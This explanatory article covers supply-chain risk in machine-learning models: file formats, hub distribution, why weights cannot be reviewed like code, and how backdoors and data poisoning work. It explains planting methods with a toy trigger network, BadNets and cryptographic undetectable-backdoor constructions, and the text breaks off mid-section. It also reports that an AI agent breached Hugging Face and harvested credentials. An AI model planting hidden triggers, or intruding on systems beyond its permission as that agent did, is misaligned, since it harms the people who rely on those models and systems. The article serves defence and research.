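# Supply-chain risk in machine-learning models: poisoned weights, triggers and why model files cannot be read like source code

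## What is in a model file, and how does it reach the people who run it?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most people and companies that run such models download their weights from a public site, usually for free, much as a software developer installs a library written by a stranger. Supply-chain risk is the chance that someone between the model's origin and its user has put something harmful into the download or swapped it for a different one.

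Most current models are neural networks. A network turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers, which multiply them by weights and add the results. The last layer gives the answer. In a language model, the answer is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training is the search for weights that give good answers, and it starts from random values. The developer runs examples through the network and measures the error, and an algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This cycle is repeated an enormous number of times, and nobody chooses the value of any particular weight.

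Fine-tuning is the same procedure as the original training, but it starts from somebody else's finished weights and uses far fewer examples, say a few thousand medical questions with good answers. It costs a small fraction as much. A fine-tuner can also leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights (often the type called LoRA) that changes the model's behaviour when the two run together.

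### The contents of the download

People speak of "the model file", and sometimes there really is just one. More often the download is a folder with several things in it:

- the weights, as arrays of numbers that programmers call tensors;
- a configuration file with the number of layers, their sizes and so on, from which software rebuilds the network around the numbers;
- the tokenizer's data, a table for cutting text into tokens and numbering them;
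- in models for conversation, a chat template, which is a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives;
- sometimes Python code, typically because the network has a design that the standard libraries do not yet support.

A patient reviewer could read everything on this list except the first item, and the first item is nearly all of the download.

A model's file format determines what the file can contain besides weights. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, relies on pickle, Python's own format for storing objects, to load models (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*). A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can run any code the file's author chose as soon as somebody loads it.

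Safetensors is a deliberately simple alternative. A short header gives each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers follow (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). There is no room for anything else, because the loader rejects a file unless the arrays listed in the header fill the rest of it exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

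GGUF is the single-file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, two programs for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains a header, a table of metadata, a list of its arrays and then the weights. The chat template is part of the metadata, whereas with pickle and safetensors it is usually a separate file next to the weights. Calling a model safe because "it's safetensors" can therefore overlook the rest of the folder, which may contain a template and a Python script even if the weights file contains nothing executable. Any of these formats can also hold poisoned weights.

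### From training data to a laptop

A language model with seven billion weights is small by current standards and can run on a good laptop. It is trained on text, much of it from the web, that the developer did not write and cannot read in full. Anyone whose pages end up in the collection has a little influence on the result. Data poisoning means using that influence deliberately, by planting examples from which the model will learn an unwanted behaviour.

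Outsiders can inspect this step less and less often. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

The original developer then trains the model. At this stage, any employee, contractor or intruder with write access to the training code, the machines or the finished weights could alter the model. When training ends, the developer uploads the package to a model hub, a public site for sharing and downloading model files.

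Hugging Face is the dominant hub. Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026, but most of them are rarely used. When Longpre and colleagues studied the site, it had 1.88 million models, and the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

At the hub, the people who could alter the model are the uploader, anyone who has stolen the uploader's credentials, and anyone who breaks into the hub itself. An attacker broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the site's data-processing code and ran commands on one of its machines. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent system, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that one of its own models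 had caused the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but this finding is preliminary because the company published it within days of the intrusion, while it was still assessing the damage. A hub's users have reason to worry about an attacker with that sort of access, since they have no independent copy of a model to compare against.

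The hub may also change hands. The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), put the number of users at more than 18 million and promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware. The purchase had not closed by 4 December 2026, and Nvidia was still aiming for the first half of 2027, subject to clearance by regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is investigating whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). That investigation concerns competition, but having so much of the traffic pass through one place matters for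 security whoever owns it.

A fine-tuner downloads the model from the hub, trains it further and uploads the result under a new name. Fine-tuning is meant to change the weights, so a changed file arouses no suspicion. Hugging Face has a field for naming the parent model, but Bin Adil and Aamir note that it is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite a measurement that more than 60% of the hub's models document no parent. Some of those must be original models, but others derive from models they don't name. In June 2024, for example, a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

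Someone called a quantizer then rewrites the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits into less memory. Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights, is a download of roughly 15 GB at 16 bits per weight, while one quantized GGUF version takes 4.4 GB, or a little under five bits per weight. Almost every stored number changes, so a user cannot check the smaller file by comparing it with the original byte by byte and would have to repeat the conversion. The quantizer usually also assembles the new GGUF file, including its chat template.

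Statistical methods can help identify where a quantized file came from. Bin Adil and Aamir sampled the weights of that Mistral file and measured their cosine similarity with the full-size original, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. This is convincing evidence that the file derives from the original, but it doesn't show that the copy is clean. Fine-tuned versions of a shared base also score 0.99 or higher against one another, and a version with a planted behaviour could presumably score just as high.

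Quantizers and repackagers have become a major distribution channel for models. Longpre and colleagues found that a single account, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The account republishes other developers' models for use on personal computers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. Anyone who downloads a model from an intermediary is in practice trusting the intermediary as well as the company that trained the model.

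The last stop is the runtime, the program on the user's machine that loads the file and runs the model. Llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio are common choices. Each is ordinary software with its own suppliers and updates, and whoever controls those can interfere with any model the program loads. The user normally chooses a model by typing or pasting its name, and entering the wrong name can fetch the wrong file.

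### What an attacker can corrupt

Plenty of people handle the model along this route, but what they could corrupt falls under three headings.

A poisoned model is one whose weights somebody has altered, by training or direct editing, so that it has a behaviour its users do not want. If the model showed this behaviour all the time, users would probably notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model shows the behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a patch in an image or a topic. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs for everyone but leave a security hole whenever a request mentions one particular bank. The bank's name is the trigger, so someone who never types it would not see the problem.

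An attacker can also put harmful code or instructions in a model file outside the weights. Such a malicious model file might contain a pickle that starts a program when the user opens it, or a chat template that adds extra instructions to the conversation. The weights can still be a faithful copy of a reputable model, and the model may work exactly as advertised.

Finally, an attacker can leave the genuine package unchanged and target how people find or load it. The attacker might publish a look-alike repository whose name differs from a popular model's by a character or two, or distribute a tampered version of a library that loads models. The victim then either downloads the wrong file or runs the genuine one through compromised software.

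A defence against one kind of attack can be useless against another. A scanner that looks for dangerous instructions in a pickle file does not check how the weights will make the model behave. A model retrained to contain a backdoor can be stored in a valid safetensors file and published under its author's real name. An attacker can also combine methods, for instance by uploading a poisoned model under a look-alike name.

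### How far one bad file can travel

A derived model starts from its parent's weights, so it begins with whatever the parent has learned. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees for the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face at the time. One example, the tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1, contains 147 models over five generations. The base model has 18 direct children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations, and only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own. Most trees are similarly broad and shallow, though some lines run to nearly 40 generations. The trees include only the relationships that uploaders declared, so real families are probably larger.

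Models derived from other models tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues compared model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany models, and found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models have a card with wording that marks it as automatically generated. Someone who picks a model several generations down therefore tends to get less information about it than users of its ancestors had, although more people have had the chance to change the model.

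Nguyen and colleagues searched code on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged for threats such as unsafe pickles. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in more than 5,000 repositories. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives and appeared in 185 software packages and over 1,200 applications hosted on Hugging Face. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories, five of which included it in container images ready for production use.

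These figures measure exposure. A flag shows only that a scanner judged a file unsafe, and a mention of the file in someone's code does not prove that it ever ran or harmed anyone. Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files in 817 repositories and extracted recurring ways that programs use flagged models. They found no step in any of these patterns that checked where the model came from or made the file safe to load.

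## Why can weights not be reviewed the way source code is?

A program that downloads a model could at least check the file for executable code, although few do. The weights are harder to check, because none of the usual ways of reviewing software fully works on them. Someone who reviews a software library reads its code, compares each new version with the last, rebuilds the program from source, runs tools that search for dangerous patterns, and asks for a small correction when they find a problem.

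The position paper *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares training data to a software library's dependencies, training code to its source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the program that users install. The comparison helps locate attacks, since an intruder can interfere at the same stages in both supply chains. But a model hub typically distributes the finished model without all the data and code that produced it. The model card may describe the missing parts, but the paper notes that nothing prevents the publisher from lying there.

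### Reading the numbers

A line of source code does something specific, and usually somebody wrote it for a reason. If a login function compares the user's password with a fixed word, a reviewer can see the comparison, ask what it is for and conclude that it shouldn't be there. Even without the source, an analyst can slowly work out what a compiled program does, because the processor's manual defines every instruction.

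A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each is 14 GB of numbers. A person reading one number per second would need about 220 years to finish. A computer can read them all in seconds, but a weight of 0.0137 means nothing on its own. Its effect depends on the numbers that arrive from earlier layers and on what later layers do with the result. In many simple networks, doubling every weight leading into a neuron (a unit that adds up its weighted inputs) and halving every weight leading out of it leaves the network's answers unchanged.

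Very different weight files can produce the same behaviour, which is one reason there is no specification for what a particular weight should be. A developer can specify behaviour, for instance that a model should refuse to help plan a burglary, but nobody knows how to turn that into a list of correct weights.

Nothing in training confines a behaviour to one part of the network, either. Each example changes many weights at once, and the same weights are used for many other examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describes neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. One cause is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. A reviewer will therefore probably not find a single neuron that accounts for a backdoor.

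### Comparing two versions

Reviewers usually read only the diff, the list of lines that changed since the last version they trusted, rather than the whole library. If an update that supposedly fixes a spelling mistake also changes the login code, reviewers can easily see that in the diff.

For a fine-tuned model, the diff can be nearly the whole file. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after further training and counted the weights whose stored values had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, only 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights were unchanged. The lowest figure is for a model with about eight billion weights, so its diff has roughly eight billion entries. If a few of the training examples had been malicious, their effects would be mixed into the same numbers as the effects of all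 the others.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, gives a shorter diff. Zhu and colleagues found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. But the 92% figure comes from a model with 30 billion weights, so about 2.5 billion numbers still changed. Some weights also appear unchanged only because 16-bit storage cannot record very small adjustments. When Zhu and colleagues made the training steps larger, most of the apparent stability disappeared.

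Five reinforcement-learning runs started from the same model but used different data, and the weights they changed overlapped more than chance would predict. The location of a change therefore seems to depend heavily on the starting model, which makes it a poor guide to what the model has learned.

### Repeating the build

With some care, software developers can make a build reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If that file matches the published program, the match shows that the program came from the source people reviewed.

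Checking a model the way a program is checked against its source code would mean training it again and comparing the weights. Outsiders can't do this for most popular models because the developers have not released the training data. An outsider who has the data also needs a lot of computing power, and will probably still get slightly different weights.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) traces this last problem to the way computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010, so the order of addition changes the answer. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split long sums into thousands of parallel pieces, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. Each discrepancy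 is tiny, but discrepancies can build up because every training step starts from the result of the previous one.

Developers can make training repeatable on one platform with one software version, and one research team reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which regards irreproducible training as largely a myth because careful control of random numbers and parallel work can prevent the problem. But repeatability is generally not guaranteed across different chips or software versions, and an auditor rarely has the developer's exact setup.

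OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-weight language model from the company Gensyn, is an attempt to remove this obstacle. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, imposed one rounding convention on all hardware, and made every random number depend only on a starting value (the seed) and a position in the sequence. They published the data, the code, a copy of the weights from every hundredth step and a digital fingerprint for each step. The full run took 29.5 days on 48 data-centre GPUs, which is too much computation for a home computer. But a volunteer can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and compare fingerprints, and many volunteers together could cover the run.

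The method made training about five times slower than a well-optimized conventional setup. Partly for this reason, Donaghy and colleagues used 400 billion training tokens, a tenth of what the comparable model OLMo 2 1B received, and their model does worse on benchmarks. An auditor also has to trust the company's proprietary library to do the arithmetic correctly.

Even a complete audit would expose only training data that the developer had added secretly, not a poisoned web page in the declared data, because repeating the declared training would include that page too. Cryptographic proofs of training could in principle let auditors check the training without repeating it, while keeping the data private. But in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no proof system that had scaled to large models at a reasonable cost.

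### Scanning for flaws and patching them

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. A tool might follow a web visitor's input through the code and raise an alarm if that input reaches a database command unchecked. This works because the dangerous operations have names and the programming language defines what they do. A clean neural network and a poisoned one with the same design perform the same multiplications and additions in the same order and differ only in their weights, so there is no forbidden instruction to search for. Practical backdoor scanners look for statistical traces instead.

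If a reviewer learns of a backdoor in some other way, the fix in software may be to delete one line. A comparable fix exists for models. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary web service whose model reveals an administrator's password after a special trigger token. A method called ROME first adds noise to the input so that the model no longer gives the password. It then restores the original activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes for an input) one layer at a time to see which layer brings the password back. Finally, it makes a small calculated change to one matrix of weights in that layer, so that the model ends its answer instead of giving the password.

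The example assumes that the reviewer already knows the trigger and the bad output, but in a supply-chain attack the reviewer knows neither. Early editing methods such as ROME also damaged the model's general abilities, although newer ones have largely reduced this problem. Finding where a behaviour arises doesn't guarantee control over it, since another part of the network may produce the same behaviour after the edit. Attackers can also use these methods to put a false fact or a harmful association into a model that otherwise works normally.

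### What interpretability research can read so far

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained network, and their work has made the weights better understood than they were a few years ago. They mostly study activations, which a common technique splits into "features", patterns that often correspond to something a person can name. Researchers can then use circuit tracing to identify which features contributed to an output.

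Until recently, people had to interpret the features in a circuit by hand. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this step by grouping features by their effects and having a language model write and score explanations of each group. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found groups responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training) that made the model give harmful advice.

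Work that compares two versions of a model is more relevant to someone checking a download. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as spreading false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. When they amplified this difference inside the fine-tuned model, it wrote about its fine-tuning subject in reply to unrelated requests. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

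*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two versions of a model give to possible next tokens. Like comparing activations, this can reveal the aim of fine-tuning even from text unrelated to that aim. Either method gives a reviewer much more useful information than a list of eight billion changed numbers.

Whether this method would catch an attacker is less clear. The reviewer needs the trusted original, and many models on Hugging Face don't name theirs. The traces in the 2025 experiments also mostly vanished when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, which an attacker could easily do too. None of those 33 models had a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes another method, Watch the Weights, that researchers tested on triggered backdoors. But that test measured how often the method flagged individual inputs, so the two sets of results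 are not comparable.

Tools for comparing models can also create some of the differences they report. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a tool that sorts features into those shared by two models and those found in only one. In one experiment, changing a term in the tool's training objective left no features in the second group.

Today's methods can sometimes detect a problem in a language model, but they can't rule one out, because they don't cover all of its computation. If researchers examine 30% of the computation and find nothing deceptive, the deception may be in the other 70%, and in practice nobody can measure the percentage. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state exactly what they examined. They also note that a complete explanation is hard even for networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the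 learned algorithm in 2023, a second found that explanation incomplete in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

For some kinds of model, there is a mathematical reason to doubt that better tools will eventually close the gap. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its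 running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Their first construction relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them, and forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible. The attacker treats each input as a message *m* followed by a space *z* that could hold a signature. Next to the original classifier *h*, the attacker adds a small network that checks signatures. The new classifier *h′* then works as follows:

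- if *z* is a valid signature of *m*, *h′*(*m*, *z*) is whatever the attacker wants;
- otherwise, *h′*(*m*, *z*) = *h*(*m*, *z*).

A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, and no feasible number of test queries will achieve that. Seeing examples of the attack doesn't help, because a signature for one message is useless for another. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already depends on that assumption.

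This first result applies to testers who can only query the model. Someone who inspects the weights still can't produce an input that triggers the backdoor, but might well notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

Their second construction withstands inspection of the weights, but only for much simpler models. One of these uses random Fourier features. It has a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone, and training sets only the output weights *w*. For an input *x*, the classifier's decision is the sign of

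Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)),

where *g*ᵢ is a list of random weights, *b*ᵢ is a random shift and ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. An honest trainer draws the *g*ᵢ from the ordinary bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden regularity: adding the secret key to *x* moves every cosine by about half a period. Half a period turns a cosine into its negative, so the whole sum changes sign and the decision flips.

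Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems, which concern short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction, for networks with one hidden layer of a more common type, relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, a statistical problem. Both results hold even if the inspector has all the weights and training data.

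The attacker in this second construction runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the training was correct would therefore not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came from. Publishing a seed for a standard generator, as in the OPEN-1B approach, should give an attacker much less freedom to manipulate them.

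Neither theorem shows that a backdoor in a given language model is undetectable. The signature result doesn't cover inspection of the weights. The random-feature result does, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. The theorems also show only that an attacker can build a well-hidden backdoor, not that the backdoors people actually plant are well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that ordinary data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

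Later work has extended the theory without closing this gap. One construction covers language models but depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still-impractical way of scrambling programs. Another builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, the standard design for language models, so that only someone with the key can trigger the backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this second construction does not fully hide the backdoor from someone who has the weights.

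In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show how to plant a backdoor in a network with many layers, provided that the first layer is random and stays fixed and that the later layers neither stretch nor squeeze differences too much. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. They also point out that in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the owner's.

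If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems rule out an efficient scanner that reliably detects every backdoor in every kind of model, so a vendor who promises one is overclaiming.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Detection may not always be necessary. A follow-up paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), compares removing backdoors without detecting them to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

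A faulty program for addition illustrates the idea. Suppose it gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, and a user needs the sum of *x* and *y*. The user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out the *u*. The user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who had corrupted the program's answer for that particular *x* and *y* would gain very little, because the program almost never receives that pair as input.

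Goldwasser and colleagues prove that related methods can neutralize backdoors in some machine-learning models. The methods use only the model's answers and assume nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor, but they require the correct answers to lie close to a function with a suitable structure, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. With addition, one can split a question into random-looking parts and reassemble the answer, but nobody knows how to do this for "write a polite reply to this customer". The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such defences might one day work on real models.

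### Source code can deceive its readers too

This comparison may overstate how well source code review works. Hardly anyone reads the libraries they install, and reading them may not be enough. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler (the program that turns source code into an executable) with two secret additions. It inserted a backdoor when it compiled the login program, and it inserted both additions again when it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete both additions from the compiler's source, and the backdoor would survive in the executables even though a reviewer could read all the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong.

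In 2024, a real attacker put a backdoor in two releases of xz, a compression library that comes with most versions of Linux. The attacker, a contributor using the name Jia Tan, had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like compressed test data, and part of the script that activated it appeared only in the release packages, not in the public source repository. The backdoor ran only commands signed with the attacker's private key, so ordinary testing could not have triggered it, much as in the first construction of Goldwasser and colleagues. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

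Open source does not guarantee safety. Weights are safer to download in one respect, because an array of numbers in a safetensors file can't open a network connection by itself. A poisoned model does harm only through its outputs and whatever acts on them. But Jia Tan hid the xz backdoor in the parts of the project that people don't read, and nearly everything in a model download goes unread too.

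Code and weights also differ in what people can do once they become suspicious. After Freund's report, engineers analysed the malicious code, identified the two affected versions and returned to older ones, mostly within days. Thompson's attack has a remedy too, which the computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out in detail. One compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the outcome with the suspect executable bit by bit. If the build gives the same bits every time and the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick, a match rules out hidden additions. Most published models come with neither a repeatable build nor the equivalent of source code that defines what the weights should be. Their users can stop using a suspicious model or train it further, but they have no comparable way to establish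 everything an attacker put into it.

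## How does a model come to misbehave only when a trigger appears?

An attacker can create a backdoor by adding some misleading examples to a model's training data, and ordinary training then produces the conditional behaviour. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) describes how this would work with a spam filter. The attacker takes typical spam, adds a small mark that readers won't notice, and labels these messages "not spam". The filter still learns to catch spam, but it also learns that the mark means "not spam". The attacker can then get most messages through by adding the mark.

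### Two goals in one training run

The error that training tries to reduce is called the loss. When somebody has planted a backdoor, it has two parts:

*L*(*θ*) = (1 − *ε*) × *C*(*θ*) + *ε* × *B*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the model's weights. *C* is the average loss on clean examples, scored against their correct answers. *B* is the average loss on examples that contain the trigger, scored against the answer the attacker wants. *ε*, between 0 and 1, sets how much *B* counts.

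For an attacker who can only plant examples, *ε* is the planted examples' share of the training data, as in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026). An attacker who runs the training can choose *ε* freely. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attack through software, which adds malicious code to the part of a training program that computes the loss. The code creates triggered examples during training and automatically balances the two parts of the loss, so the attacker never needs to see the data or the finished model.

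The two goals conflict only on inputs that contain the trigger, and the clean data has few or none of those. Suppose the spam filter has weights for 1,000 features, but ordinary emails use only 100 of them. The other 900 features are always zero on ordinary mail, so their weights can take any value without changing a decision. If the attacker's mark switches on one of those unused features, training can give it a large weight towards "not spam" without affecting *C*. Manoj and Blum call this spare room "memorization capacity" and describe the outcome as learning "two classifiers in one".

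Some models don't have enough capacity to learn a response to a trigger alongside their normal task. Manoj and Blum prove that if a linear classifier must keep its weights small and the trigger can change a message only slightly, then with enough poisoned examples no setting of the weights fits all the data. The failure to fit would show that something was wrong. Large neural networks usually aren't so tightly restricted.

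### A backdoor with one hidden unit

A tiny network is enough to show the mechanism. Imagine a filter that estimates the probability that a message is safe, and an attacker who wants it to block any message containing the words "amber", "ferry" and "quartz". Let *a*, *b* and *c* each be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it isn't. One hidden unit computes

*h* = max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2).

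With two of the words, the sum inside the brackets is 0, and with fewer it is negative, so *h* is 0 in both cases. *h* is 1 only when all three words appear. Suppose the rest of the network gives a harmless message a score of 4, and this unit subtracts 10 when it is active. The score is then *s* = 4 − 10*h*, and the usual formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns it into a probability.

| Trigger words present | *h* | Score | Probability of "safe" |
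|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | −6 | 0.0025 |

The loss for one example is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer. For a clean, safe message, the loss is 0.018 with or without the hidden unit. For a triggered message that the attacker has labelled "unsafe", it is 4.02 without the unit and 0.0025 with it. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and the rest are like the clean message, adding the unit cuts the average loss from 0.058 to 0.018 without raising the loss on any clean example.

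Training finds these numbers gradually. Each poisoned message strengthens the connections from the three words and makes the unit's effect on the score more negative. If the unit also starts to respond to "amber" and "ferry" without "quartz", the filter will block some clean messages, and the loss on those messages will push the unit's threshold back up. The clean data therefore makes the trigger more specific, but only where it contains near misses. If no clean message contains both "amber" and "ferry", training does little to make the unit require "quartz" as well.

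### From one unit to a whole network

Someone who inspected this toy network would soon notice the odd unit, but real training usually spreads the rule over many units that also have other functions.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a trigger through three language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. During the original training, the models' developers had planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to French or German when a three-word Latin phrase appears. The researchers ran each model on text with the real phrase and on text with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then copied activations from the first run into the second to see which ones made the French or German continuation more likely. The models had detected the phrase by a point between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers.

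They also looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each model and language, they listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for continuing ordinary French or German text. Three to six heads appeared on both lists, where chance would give fewer than one. The model apparently detects the phrase and then uses the heads it already has for writing French or German. If other backdoors work this way, the poisoned examples only have to connect a detector to behaviour the model has already learned. However, switching off the shared heads hurt both triggered and ordinary German but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, and nobody has yet shown that harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts.

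### BadNets and the yellow sticker

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). Their main experiment used a detector that sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training pictures of stop signs and labelled these pictures as speed-limit signs.

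The resulting model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained model, so a buyer who checked only the average would probably have accepted it. The average hides a larger drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

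The trigger was fairly easy to locate inside this network, though Gu and colleagues already knew which trigger to test. In the last layer that extracts visual features, three groups of neurons were active only when a sticker was present.

They then simulated a user in Sweden who downloads the American model and adapts it. They kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained the rest from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which fall into five categories. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% scored by a model adapted from an unpoisoned original. The sticker reduced the backdoored model's accuracy by 13.3 points, to 61.6%, but the unpoisoned model's by only 2.5, so most of the damage came from the original poisoning. The attack was still weaker than the American one, because retraining had replaced the layers that turned "sticker"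 into a particular wrong answer. The surviving neurons mainly made the new model less accurate when the sticker was present.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Gu and colleagues considered it notable that an attack on a simple digit classifier worked when "only" 10% of the training images were poisoned. Nobody could poison 10% of a large language model's training text. Later work on language models assumed much smaller shares, such as 0.1%, but even that would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

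Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure before a model has learned to follow instructions.

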